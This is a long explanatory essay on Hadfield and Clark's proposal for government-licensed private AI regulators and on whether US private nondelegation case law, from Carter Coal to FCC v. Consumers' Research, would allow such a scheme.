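# Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets proposal for AI and the constitutional limits on private regulators

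## What Hadfield and Clark propose

In a regulatory market, companies must buy oversight from one of several competing private regulators licensed by the government. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose using such markets to govern artificial intelligence. The government would decide what results regulation must achieve. Private firms and nonprofits would set detailed requirements to achieve those results and check that AI companies comply. In the United States, the proposal faces a legal difficulty because courts limit the regulatory power that federal law may give to private bodies.

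*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), published in the Winter issue of the law journal *Jurimetrics*, is the fullest statement of the proposal. Hadfield and Clark start from two failings in how Western governments now approach AI.

### The technical and democratic deficits

The technical deficit is that governments can demand that an AI system be fair or robust but cannot yet specify what that means for how the system must perform. Hadfield and Clark contrast this with Canada's toy safety rules, which give manufacturers a standard they can test against. A soft toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nobody has an equivalent test for an "explainable" model, and fairness has several statistical measures that no system can satisfy all at once.

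The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have looked to private standard-setting organisations, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), to supply the detail of AI regulation. Hadfield and Clark call this a false hope. ISO's management standard for AI tells a business to adopt a responsible-AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness and assess its impacts, but leaves the technical decisions to the business.

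A standards body that did supply the detail would have a democratic deficit, because private people who do not answer to the public would be making political choices. Industry experts, mostly engineers, fill ISO's technical committees, and most of them work for the companies that will adopt the standards. Anyone who wants to read a standard has to buy it, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen. They accept engineers setting standards where everyone wants the same thing. When the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, everyone wanted to prevent explosions. They do not think the same holds for discrimination. ISO has published a technical report on bias in AI, with a set of statistical metrics, but elsewhere in the economy judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as discrimination.

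Hadfield and Clark's survey shows that a government can avoid the technical deficit. A Chinese standards body, acting with government authority, requires generative models to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions they should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those they should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that it is still unknown how these thresholds affect the quality and cost of the systems. They also point out that the Chinese party-state can intervene directly in the companies it regulates, while Western governments cannot.

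### How the idea developed

Hadfield introduced the general model in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, as a response to the strains that a global economy puts on national law. Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed the first version for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a preprint dated December 2019, when both had ties to the AI company OpenAI. Their worked example was commercial drones. Image-recognition software can fail badly when someone makes tiny, deliberate changes to its input, known as an adversarial attack. In one demonstration, a model that had recognised a panda identified the altered picture as a gibbon. Private regulators would compete to develop defences. They could test their clients' models against sets of attacks kept hidden from the clients, and they would have to satisfy government on measures such as how often attacks succeeded in use.

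The 2019 paper is the most specific in the series about legal mechanisms. Clark and Hadfield wrote that a statute would have to set the outcomes or let a public overseer set them, empower the overseer to license and supervise private regulators, and require drone companies to buy regulatory services from one. The statute would probably also have to override other regulatory requirements. If no legislature acted, they thought an industry consortium could run a voluntary version and later hand it to a public agency.

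In 2023 Hadfield and Clark rewrote the paper, dropped the drone example and built the argument around the two deficits. The 2026 article keeps that structure and adds a section on China, a longer list of risks and a new worked example about frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems.

Hadfield has since presented regulatory markets alongside two registration schemes, one for frontier models and one for autonomous AI agents, in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* (May 2026), she and Freedman, the head of the policy organisation Fathom, back a milder variant in which government-licensed "independent verification organizations" test AI developers' systems. Under a bill in Ohio, a developer that submitted to such testing would gain a rebuttable legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care.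 A developer could decline the testing, whereas the proposal in *Legal Infrastructure* would require it to buy regulatory services.

### The steps of the market

The scheme has three actors. Targets are the companies and other organisations that government wants to regulate, here those that build or deploy AI. Private regulators, which may be for-profit or nonprofit, sell regulatory services to targets, and government regulates these private regulators.

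Government first sets outcome targets, which are numbers or principles that define the results it requires but not how to reach them. For self-driving cars, a target might be a maximum accident rate or a principle such as "maintaining public confidence in road safety", which is much harder to measure.

The government then licenses several private regulators in the same field. Each applicant must show that its approach achieves the outcome targets. For example, a firm that wanted to regulate the use of AI in hiring would have to show that its system achieves non-discrimination as the government defines it. Every regulated company must then sign a contract with a licensed regulator and pay for the service, but it can choose which regulator to use and switch later.

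Targets would choose regulators on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark maintain that regulators would not compete on quality, meaning how far they achieve the public goals, because each must meet the required outcomes to keep its licence. This argument depends on government being able to measure those outcomes well. If it cannot, a regulator may be cheap because it is lenient rather than because its method is good, and targets would have a strong incentive to choose it.

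So the proposal depends mainly on the last step, the audit. In banking, government could take random samples of transactions from one regulator's clients and check how much money laundering had gone undetected. For drones, it could try to break into the systems itself. If a regulator failed, government could suspend its licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it. Government would also have to keep the market competitive, perhaps by capping any one regulator's share and keeping it easy for clients to switch regulators.

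Private regulators could write rules, inspect and punish in the ordinary way, but Hadfield and Clark hope they will also develop new tools for regulating AI. A regulator of self-driving cars might require access to the vehicles' data, use machine learning to spot behaviour that raises the risk of accidents, and even build technology that lets it modify the cars' algorithms. The main reason for having a market is to draw investment into such tools. Investors put billions into making AI more capable and very little into tools for governing it, and Hadfield and Clark do not believe that government engineers have the incentives or the backing to close the gap.

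Hadfield and Clark also want the market to be international. In their illustration, seven regulators check whether facial recognition systems treat demographic groups equally. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one convenes panels of people, similar to juries. One country licenses all seven, while another distrusts the panels and licenses only the other six. A company picks a regulator according to the countries it wants to sell in, and each government still sets its own outcome targets.

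A private regulator's authority over a company would come from their contract and from "authorization from governments to collect fines or impose requirements", which would apply only to companies that have signed up with that regulator. The contract is only partly voluntary, because a company may choose its regulator but must have one. Hadfield and Clark do not elaborate on the government's authorisation, set no limit on fines, and do not say whether a private regulator could bar a company from operating. Clark and Hadfield's 2019 version listed the capacity to "revoke licenses to operate" among the regulators' powers. The 2026 version omits the phrase, but a company that every regulator turned away would presumably still have to stop trading.

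### Licensed red-teaming for bioweapon risk

Hadfield and Clark use red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, to show how their scheme would work for one policy objective: reducing the risk that someone misuses a frontier model to create a biological weapon. AI companies already do red-teaming, at first with their own staff and more recently with outside groups such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

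Government would first announce when it expected to license independent red-teaming companies, and a date by which every developer of frontier models, whether open or closed, must have a paid contract with one. It would then set the licensing criteria. Because the science is young, it would start by appointing an expert group to judge applicants against a general principle. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a company's testing must warrant "high confidence that a model is not vulnerable" to state-of-the-art attempts to use it to increase non-state groups' ability to produce the bioterror toxins that the US Centers for Disease Control classifies in categories A, B and C.

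Hadfield and Clark leave the expert group to interpret nearly every term in that principle, including what counts as high confidence, not vulnerable and state of the art. The group could give early guidance to likely applicants, rule on the first applications and then re-examine licence holders, quite often at first. Over time it would add qualitative requirements or specific metrics to the principle. The outcome target would therefore start as one sentence, and the group's decisions about particular firms would define what it requires in practice. Hadfield and Clark do not say who would sit on the group or what procedure it would follow.

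### Risks the authors concede

The red-teaming example comes close to the first danger on Hadfield and Clark's list, because few companies build frontier models. If only two or three companies develop a given type of AI, there may be too little business to support several regulators, each of which needs more than one client and a real prospect of losing them. Hadfield and Clark would use competition law, caps on market share and rules that make switching easy, but these remedies would only divide up the existing business. Licensing across many countries is the better answer because it would bring in more clients, but it depends on other governments joining in.

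Capture is a more familiar danger, because private regulators would be selling to the companies they regulate, and the two could cooperate to cheat on the government's goals. Hadfield and Clark reply that government would watch results and could withdraw licences, that rival regulators would have a motive to expose one another, and that officials would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. These safeguards depend on an active government, and they name the failure to invest in oversight as a core risk. They offer two warnings, which they had set out at length in 2019.

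One parallel is the credit rating agencies. From the 1970s the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies to rate them, while US financial rules increasingly relied on the ratings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the agencies without supervising them directly and shielded them from lawsuits. A 2006 statute gave the SEC more power but barred it from regulating the substance or methods of ratings. In 2008 whole classes of securities fell from the top grade to junk almost overnight. Clark and Hadfield concluded that without strong oversight private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards. They cited evidence that one agency, Standard & Poor's, recovered from a blow to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. They also noted that so many rules had come to depend on the agencies that a threat to withdraw approval was hard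 to believe. This is the closer of the two parallels to a regulatory market, because in both the supervised company picks and pays its supervisor.

The other warning is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of its safety certification to units inside the manufacturers, staffed by people the manufacturers managed. A government investigation in 2015 found that one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing work on the agency's behalf, had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. Hadfield and Clark accept that independent regulators would remove the manufacturer's conflict of interest but would not solve the problem of one inspector overseeing so many people. They write that fees from the targets of regulation would cover part of its cost, but government would still need a robust budget and more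 technical experts of its own. The model also cannot create the political will to regulate the technology industry. They also foresee the opposite problem, in which legislators respond to a bad accident by dictating the details of regulation and undercut the private regulators.

Hadfield and Clark also had a more hopeful precedent in 2019. Five countries, including the United States, accept a single audit of a medical device manufacturer by an approved private auditor, and officials audit the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018, which is good evidence that companies will use such a system. But governments set the standards, which can be highly prescriptive, so the system provides little evidence about private bodies that devise their own requirements.

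In April 2024, 33 participants discussed the practical gaps at a workshop at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield used to direct. She described them, in The Hill Times' *How AI regulation can drive Canada’s economic future* (2025), as coming from government, big technology companies, AI assurance firms, civil society and universities. According to the institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, a summary of the workshop's 2025 report, participants found the foundations in place but wanted clearer government goals and more expertise, working arrangements for licensing and insurance, and pilot projects. The institute does not list constitutional authority among the areas for further work.

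### Constitutional limits and appeals

In the 2026 article, Hadfield and Clark also do not discuss any US constitutional limit on giving regulatory power to private bodies. Their one reference to "constitutional dangers" concerns reliance on standards organisations and cites a commentary on the EU's draft AI Act. They argue that private regulators would be legitimate because public institutions would set the outcomes and control the licences, which would keep the regulators democratically accountable. Hadfield and Freedman make the same argument and point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of the SEC.

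The article also provides no way to appeal a private regulator's decision to government. It comes closest when it lists "conflict or complaint management procedures" among the techniques that private regulators might develop for themselves. A company that thought its regulator had fined it wrongly could switch to another regulator, but Hadfield and Clark describe no way for it to ask a public official to review the fine. The powers they give to government apply to the regulator's licence and to the market as a whole. In 2019 Clark and Hadfield had presented a model with stronger public oversight, which the 2026 article omits. This was the Legal Services Board, which approves the bodies that regulate lawyers in England and Wales. If one of those bodies seems likely to miss its statutory objectives, the Board may intervene in how it regulates, as well as seek to cancel its approval.

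## When federal law may give power to private bodies

The private nondelegation doctrine is the U.S. constitutional rule most directly relevant to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. It bars the federal government from giving a private body unsupervised governmental power. Agencies may use private help, but the private body must "function subordinately to" an agency with authority over its work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), a legal briefing for Congress. This condition, known as subordination, comes from court decisions, and judges still disagree about which part of the Constitution supports it.

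### Three rules it resembles

Courts often discuss the doctrine together with three other limits on federal power, and one statute can break several of them.

The intelligible principle test applies when Congress delegates power to a public agency. Because the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, Congress has to tell the agency what general policy to pursue and where its authority ends. The test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has upheld laws that told officials little more than to set "fair and equitable" prices.

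Among other things, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process forbids the government to take away someone's liberty or property through a decision-maker with a financial stake in the outcome. This rule applies equally to public officials and private bodies. The law professor Alexander Volokh (2023), in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, gives the example of judges paid from the fines they impose.

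Under the Appointments Clause, anyone who fills a continuing position established by law and exercises significant federal authority is an "officer of the United States". The President must normally nominate officers and the Senate must confirm them, though Congress can allow a simpler process for inferior officers.

Most judges who have addressed the question think Congress cannot satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine just by giving a private body the same clear guidance it gives an agency. Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence in the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) helps to explain why. Kavanaugh wrote that when Congress supplies an intelligible principle, the official who fills in the details is exercising executive power, which the Constitution gives to the President. He was writing about public agencies, but his reasoning also has a consequence for private bodies.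 A company has no share in the President's power, and precise instructions limit what it may do without making it part of the executive branch. Judge Janice Rogers Brown of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached that conclusion in 2013, writing that an intelligible principle "cannot rescue a statute empowering private parties to wield regulatory authority".

The majority in *Consumers' Research* also treated the two rules as separate. A law breaks the public rule when it authorises an agency to legislate, and it breaks the private rule when it "allows non-governmental entities to govern". A precise outcome target would therefore help a regulatory market satisfy the public rule, but a court would still have to examine what the private regulators did.

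### The coal cases

The rule on giving power to private bodies goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). In the Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935, Congress created a commission of five presidential appointees and barred them from having financial interests in the industry. But the Act let coal producers and miners, rather than the commission, set miners' wages and hours. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum hours with more than half of the mine workers, those hours bound the whole industry. Agreements on minimum wages worked the same way within each district or group of districts.

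Producers were formally free to reject the code that contained these rules. A producer that stayed out paid a 15 per cent tax on its coal, while one that joined got nine-tenths of the tax back. The federal government also would not buy coal from producers outside the code or let its contractors use such coal on federal work. James Carter, president of the Carter Coal Company and a shareholder, sued to stop the company from joining.

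The Court treated the code as compulsory. Justice Sutherland wrote that to accept it in these circumstances was "to surrender to force". This matters for any scheme that works through contracts, because it means that a company's signature does not prove that it consented. Sutherland called the power over wages and hours "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because Congress had given it to private persons whose interests might be adverse to those of others in the same business, rather than to officials, who are presumably disinterested. He reasoned that regulating coal production, unlike producing coal, was a governmental activity, and that nobody could be given the power to regulate the business of another person, "and especially of a competitor".

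Sutherland used the language of delegation but based his conclusion on the due process clause, and lawyers have argued ever since about which decided the case. Chief Justice Hughes, writing separately, treated them as different defects. He wrote that the Act gave away legislative power without any standards and, "apart from" that, let one group make rules for others who had never agreed to them. According to a post on the law blog Balkinization, *a modest revision of accepted wisdom* (2017), the majority's objection was based on due process, not the separation of powers. On that reading, Congress could cure the defect by choosing a private body with no stake in the matter, but this would not help if the objection is to private power as such.

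The Court also held that Congress could not regulate mining wages because mining was not interstate commerce, a view it abandoned within a few years. No justice defended the delegation in 1936. Justice Cardozo, dissenting, would have upheld the Act's separate price-fixing system, but he thought it too early to rule on wages and hours and said his silence did not mean he agreed with the majority.

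Congress replaced the Act in 1937 with a version that dropped the labour provisions, and the Court considered it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). About twenty district boards, made up of coal producers, now proposed minimum prices under standards written into the statute. A public commission could approve, disapprove or modify each proposal. Producers still had a strong reason to join the code, since those outside it faced a tax of 19.5 per cent. An Arkansas mining company that had stayed out sued to avoid the tax.

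Justice Douglas rejected the private delegation argument in five sentences. He wrote that the code members "function subordinately to the Commission", which set the prices and had "authority and surveillance" over their activities. The scheme was "unquestionably valid" because Congress had not entrusted law-making to the industry. Douglas separately found that Congress had given the commission enough guidance. Only Justice McReynolds disagreed with the result.

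Under both statutes, coal companies with a direct interest in the outcome helped regulate their rivals, and a heavy tax pushed the rivals into the scheme. The later Act regulated prices instead of wages, and it left the decision to a public commission. Douglas relied on the second difference, but he did not ask how often the commission changed what the boards proposed.

### Amtrak and the self-interested regulator

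Some bodies that look private are part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the private nondelegation doctrine does not apply to them. The Supreme Court's *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) concerned Amtrak, the passenger rail company that Congress created in 1970. Amtrak runs most of its trains on track owned by freight railroads, where the law gives its trains priority. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and a public agency, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), to jointly write performance standards for passenger trains. If they did not finish within 180 days, any party involved could ask for an arbitrator, whose decision would be binding.

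The standards, issued in 2010, required Amtrak trains to be on time between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the route and the year. They also allowed a host railroad to be responsible for no more than 900 minutes of delay for every 10,000 miles travelled. Amtrak's own conductors decided who was to blame for a delay. If a train's punctuality stayed below 80 per cent for two quarters in a row, another federal agency, the Surface Transportation Board, could investigate. If it found that a freight railroad had failed to give Amtrak priority, it could order the railroad to pay damages to Amtrak.

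The freight railroads objected that Congress had let Amtrak, a private company, regulate its own industry. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 2013, in an opinion by Judge Brown that relied on the statute's statement that Amtrak is not a government agency and must operate as a for-profit corporation. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside, holding that Congress's label could not decide the constitutional question. The Secretary of Transportation held all of Amtrak's preferred stock and most of its common stock, and was one of its nine directors. The President appointed seven of the others with the Senate's consent and could remove them at will. Congress also set many of Amtrak's goals, dictated some of its routes and purchases, and had given it more than $41 billion in 43 years.

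An earlier case about the same company, *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), supplies a shorter test. As the Congressional Research Service summarizes it, the test is whether the government created the corporation by statute, did so to advance governmental objectives, and kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors. Some courts still apply this test, while others weigh the wider set of facts that the Supreme Court considered in 2015. The choice would hardly matter for a private regulator of the kind Hadfield and Clark describe, because a firm founded by investors or donors would fail either test. A licence to operate gives the government no seats on the firm's board.

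The Supreme Court sent the case back to the D.C. Circuit, which ruled in 2016 that the law violated due process. Amtrak had a commercial interest in how freight railroads used their track, and the statute let it help write rules for them. The court applied *Carter Coal*'s objection to self-interested regulators even though Amtrak now counted as public. The FRA was not an adequate check, because Amtrak could refuse to agree with it and take the dispute to arbitration. The court also found that the arbitrator would exercise an officer's power without the appointment the Constitution requires. Volokh adds that Judge Brown repeated her argument against private delegation, applying it to a different part of the scheme.

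In 2018 the same court struck out the arbitration clause but kept the joint power to write standards. Without arbitration, Amtrak could impose nothing unless the FRA agreed, and the court considered that this cured the due process problem. Amtrak was just as self-interested as before, but a disinterested agency could now stop it. This fits *Sunshine Anthracite*, where the coal producers also had an interest but the commission made the final decision.

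### Approval that an agency gives freely

*Consumers' Research* is the Supreme Court's latest full discussion of the private rule. A 1996 statute requires telecommunications carriers to pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose a private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, to run the fund. Each quarter the company projects the fund's expenses and adds up carriers' expected revenues. The FCC divides the expenses by the revenues to get the contribution factor, which is the percentage of its own projected revenue that each carrier must pay. The factor for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2 per cent. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit group, challenged it in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

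A three-judge panel rejected the challenge. It found no private delegation problem because the company was wholly subordinate to the FCC, as the Harvard Law Review's *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2025) recounts. The full Fifth Circuit disagreed, holding that Congress's broad grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on the company were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone.

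The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Kagan found that the company is subordinate to the FCC, which appoints its directors, approves its budget and forbids it to make policy. If a rule is unclear, the company must ask the FCC what to do. Anyone harmed by one of the company's actions can have the FCC review it afresh. The FCC also controls the contribution factor. It reviews the company's projections, revises them if necessary, publishes the factor and then has 14 days to change it.

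The challengers replied that the FCC's review was a rubber stamp. Kagan answered that the review was sufficient because the company's recommendations could not take effect without FCC approval, "regardless of how freely given." *Sunshine Anthracite* had not depended on how often the commission rejected the producers' prices either. She also doubted that a high approval rate proves much. Former FCC commissioners had told the Court that the company shares its projections informally before submitting them, so the FCC and the company may resolve disagreements out of public view. Or they may have little to disagree about, because FCC rules already determine who is eligible for a subsidy and how to calculate it.

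So the legal test is whether the agency has the power to decide, and a court need not assess how closely the agency considers each proposal. This test favours any scheme in which private proposals take effect only after officials approve them. But the company's task was narrow. It did arithmetic on revenue and estimated the cost of programmes that the FCC had already defined. Kagan described it as "exercising no government power (but merely giving advice)". The decision gives much less support to a private body that acts on a regulated firm before any official has approved the action.

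Kagan also rejected the Fifth Circuit's theory that a broad grant of power to an agency and the agency's use of private advice could be unlawful in combination even if each was lawful alone. The Fifth Circuit had borrowed this theory from a 2010 case in which two layers of job protection together left the President unable to control an official. Both layers restricted the same presidential power, so each made the other worse. A broad grant and the use of private advice raise different concerns, so they do not compound in this way.

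Justice Gorsuch's dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined, did not dispute any of this. Gorsuch thought Congress's grant of power to the FCC was enough to decide the case, so he did not address the private delegation question. He argued that the contributions were taxes for which Congress had set neither a rate nor a cap. The contribution factor had risen from less than 4 per cent in 1998 to nearly 37 per cent in 2025 without any change to the statute.

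Gorsuch listed some objections the parties had not raised. Most of the company's directors represent carriers or groups that benefit from the subsidies, which might violate due process, and its leaders might be federal officers who were not properly appointed. The majority did not rule on those points, so a private body that passes the subordination test can still face a challenge over its directors' interests or its leaders' appointments.

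### Whether the doctrine exists

Justice Jackson joined Kagan's opinion but doubted that a separate private nondelegation doctrine exists. She wrote that nothing in the Constitution's text appears to support a flat ban on private delegation, and she cited Volokh on the lack of support in history and precedent.

Volokh argues that judges have merged several rules that exist for different reasons. Congress cannot give away its legislative power, whoever receives it. Only properly appointed people may hold significant federal authority. And nobody, public or private, may use coercive power unfairly, for instance while profiting from the result. He finds no general ban on delegating to private bodies in any of these rules. By his count, the Supreme Court has upheld private delegations at least four times under the ordinary test for delegating legislative power and has never used that test to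 strike one down. He thinks *Carter Coal* was rightly decided, but as a due process case about regulation by competitors.

In Volokh's view, Congress can cure each defect separately, by supplying an intelligible principle, having the President appoint the person who will use the power, or changing how that person earns money. These cures might not help a regulatory market. Volokh accepts that a corporation cannot be an officer of the United States, so a licensed firm that exercised significant federal authority on a continuing basis would face an Appointments Clause problem. He supported a challenge on that ground to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act (HISA), which lets a private corporation propose and enforce racing rules under the Federal Trade Commission.

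Several judges, however, want the courts to enforce the doctrine more strictly. In separate opinions in the Amtrak case, Justices Alito and Thomas reasoned that the Constitution gives federal power only to Congress, the executive and the courts, and a private body belongs to none of them. In 2021 Judge Ho of the Fifth Circuit objected to judging states' healthcare contracts by a private actuarial board's standards. When that case reached the Supreme Court in 2022, Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch agreed not to hear it, but wrote that the Court would need to clarify the doctrine in future. Later that year Judge Duncan, also of the Fifth Circuit, relied on the principle that "federal power can be wielded only by the federal government" to strike down HISA's original rule-making provisions.

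Both sides would strike down the wage and hour rules in *Carter Coal*, and both can accept a private body that only advises. They disagree about a disinterested private body that makes binding decisions under clear instructions from Congress. Volokh would find no breach of the rule on legislative power and would then ask about appointments and fairness. Alito and Thomas would find the arrangement unconstitutional simply because a private body exercises federal power. *Consumers' Research* supports the stricter side in one respect, because six justices applied subordination as a separate test and did not treat an intelligible principle as sufficient. But the majority did not need to consider whether the doctrine should exist, because the challenge failed even under it.

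### The questions a court would ask

A court faced with a regulatory market would have four questions to work through.

Whether a body is private depends on who created it, what goals it must serve and who controls its board, regardless of what the statute calls it.

A private body exercises governmental power when it sets terms that bind an unwilling business, but not when it only estimates costs for an agency. Putting the terms in a contract makes little difference if the law penalises companies that refuse to sign.

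Under *Consumers' Research*, an agency is the decision-maker if nothing takes effect without its approval. It is less clear who decides when a private body acts first and the agency can reverse it afterwards. Appeals courts have split on that question in cases about HISA's enforcement powers.

**Does the body have interests adverse to those it regulates?** This question applies even if the body is governmental, as Amtrak is. A self-interested body may propose rules if a disinterested agency can reject them. Unlike the coal producers, private regulators would not usually compete with the companies they regulate. But one that kept the fines it collected would have a financial stake in imposing them, much like the judges in Volokh's example.

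## Whether licences and outcome targets keep rule-making public

Hadfield and Clark argue that a regulatory market keeps regulation democratic because government sets the outcomes and controls the licences. An opponent could accept both points and still object that private firms would be making federal rules. The objection runs as follows:

1. The law makes every AI company sign up with a private regulator, so that regulator's requirements are compulsory.
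2. The private regulator writes those requirements, and the licensing agency does not.
3. A licence approves the regulator's general method, not each requirement it adds later.
4. The regulator therefore does not function subordinately to the agency, and the scheme breaks the private nondelegation doctrine.

Hadfield and Clark want private firms to translate the outcomes that government sets into technical requirements, and they want public oversight to focus on those firms instead of on the requirements. This supports much of the objection that their proposal would make rule-making private. A defender of the proposal would have to show that companies consent to the requirements, that the targets leave private regulators little policy to make, or that government keeps enough control after it grants a licence.

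### Consent and the duty to buy

A company in a regulatory market signs a contract with its regulator and can switch to another. The signature counts for little after *Carter Coal*, and a recent horse racing case treats a compulsory agreement the same way. Under HISA, people in thoroughbred racing must agree to follow the rules of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the private corporation that writes them. When horsemen's associations challenged the Authority's powers in the Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Duncan cited this agreement as part of the injury that entitled them to sue.

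The right to switch regulators is a better reply. In *Carter Coal*, a majority of producers and miners could fix working hours for the whole industry, and a producer who disagreed had no other code to join. Under the proposal, an AI company that dislikes one regulator's requirements can choose another regulator. On this view, the law requires a company only to meet the government's outcome target, and each private rulebook is one optional way of doing so.

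The strength of this reply depends on what the other regulators offer. There may be only two or three licensed testers for frontier models, because there are few developers to pay them. If the government's expert group comes to expect a particular test from every licence holder, they will all adopt it. Switching also takes time, which a company may not have when its model fails a test just before release. If companies can easily avoid any strict requirement by switching, the market will regulate them only as well as the government can measure the results. The reply is therefore stronger for car accidents, which officials can count, than for the risk that someone will use a model to make a weapon.

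The consent would be more convincing if companies had a public alternative. If a company could prove directly to the agency, at similar cost, that it met the target, it would not have to follow any private body's rules. Hadfield and Clark do not offer this option. They distinguish their scheme from ordinary performance-based regulation, which sets a result and leaves the method to the company.

### Voluntary schemes and state law

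In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes making private oversight optional, which would avoid the duty to buy it. Government would authorise several competing private bodies, and a frontier developer could submit to one. If that body found that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would gain protection from tort claims (civil claims for harm) over customers' misuse of its models. A developer that declined would stay under existing law.

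Ball's offer puts less pressure on companies than the coal tax did. Congress used the tax to push producers into the code, whereas a developer that turned down Ball's offer would be no worse off than before. The difference would shrink if courts began to award damages large enough to ruin an uncertified company. Developers would consent to the scheme, but it would also give a private body some power over people who had not consented. If a criminal used a certified model to harm someone, the victim could lose a claim against the developer because the private body had approved the developer's practices.

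California considered a similar protection and dropped it. In the spring of 2025, SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil claims over harm from certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury called this protection a "certification shield". Private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would have issued the certificates.

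The governor signed a much milder version on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced on GovBuddy's page *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and those designated must report on them every year. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the Act is relevant but not conclusive, so a judge or jury still decides whether the developer is liable. The Act therefore gives private verifiers very little power that anyone could challenge.

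A state could go further and copy the duty to buy. Volokh points out that the federal separation of powers binds only the federal government, while due process also binds the states. The disagreement about which clause decided *Carter Coal* therefore affects state regulatory markets. If the case rests on due process, an AI company could use it against a state's market as well as a federal one, but if it rests on the separation of powers, the company could use it only against a federal one. A state's own constitution may also restrict what it can delegate.

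### How much policy a target settles

If government sets a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, it makes the main policy decision, which is how many accidents to tolerate. The private regulator chooses how to reach that rate, but this choice can also involve policy. One regulator might make the cars drive slowly everywhere, while another might keep them out of neighbourhoods with difficult roads. Both approaches could result in the same number of accidents, but the second would deprive some people of the service. Government can settle more of these questions by adding targets. Hadfield and Clark suggest a threshold for traffic congestion as well as accidents, and one for consumers' access to credit in banking.

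The bioweapon target, which requires "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable, settles much less. Someone has to decide how many failed attacks are enough, how much skill and time to assume the attacker has, and whether a small amount of help counts. Hadfield and Clark give these questions to the government's expert group, so the vague wording does not by itself transfer policy-making to private testers. But the group would answer them when it assessed a tester's whole system, first for the licence and then at intervals. Between assessments, the tester would have to answer them itself for a particular model, and its client would have to accept the answer.

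Defenders of the proposal have a better reply to the claim that private firms write the rules when the government sets a numerical target. The reply is incomplete, because a company has to comply with its private regulator's methods as well as the target. Whether those methods count as public rules depends on how much power the agency has over them.

### Private standards and public approval

The Fifth Circuit's *Texas v. Rettig* (2021) is the closest precedent for a private body adding requirements after the government has accepted that body. The case concerned Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme that pays for healthcare for people on low incomes. Many states pay insurers a monthly premium for each patient, and the federal government refunds the state part of it if the rate is "actuarially sound". A 2002 rule of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required an actuary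 to certify each rate and follow the practice standards of the Actuarial Standards Board, a private organisation.

In 2015 the Actuarial Standards Board issued a standard that counted taxes and fees among an insurer's costs, including a new federal fee on health insurers from which Congress had exempted the states. Six states sued. In *State v. United States*, the federal trial court in the Northern District of Texas said that actuaries could no longer certify a contract unless the state covered the insurer's fee, and that HHS would not approve a contract without the certificate. The court found an unlawful delegation and awarded the states more than $479 million.

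The Fifth Circuit reversed, holding that an agency may make its approval conditional on an outsider's judgement if that judgement is reasonably connected to what the agency must decide. Actuaries are experts in whether rates are sound, and federal agencies had adopted more than 1,200 private standards in a similar way. The court added that even if HHS had delegated power, it had done so lawfully, because it had reviewed and accepted the Board's standards and kept the final decision. HHS's own actuaries checked the data, assumptions and methods behind each rate before another office approved the contract.

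HHS had accepted the Board's standards thirteen years before the Board issued the disputed one. That resembles a licence, because the agency approved a source of rules and the source later produced a new one. But the court did not have to decide whether the earlier acceptance covered a real change, because it found that sound rates always had to include taxes and fees. Volokh thinks that adopting private rules this way, so that they bind however they change, can raise a problem under the rule on delegating legislative power. The case also led Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch to call for a clearer doctrine.

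*Rettig* also differs from a regulatory market because HHS made a public decision about every contract. Hadfield and Clark's proposal includes no such decision about each AI model. Government could add one by approving every release itself and requiring a private certificate first. That would fit *Rettig* well, but it would return to officials much of the work that the market is supposed to relieve them of.

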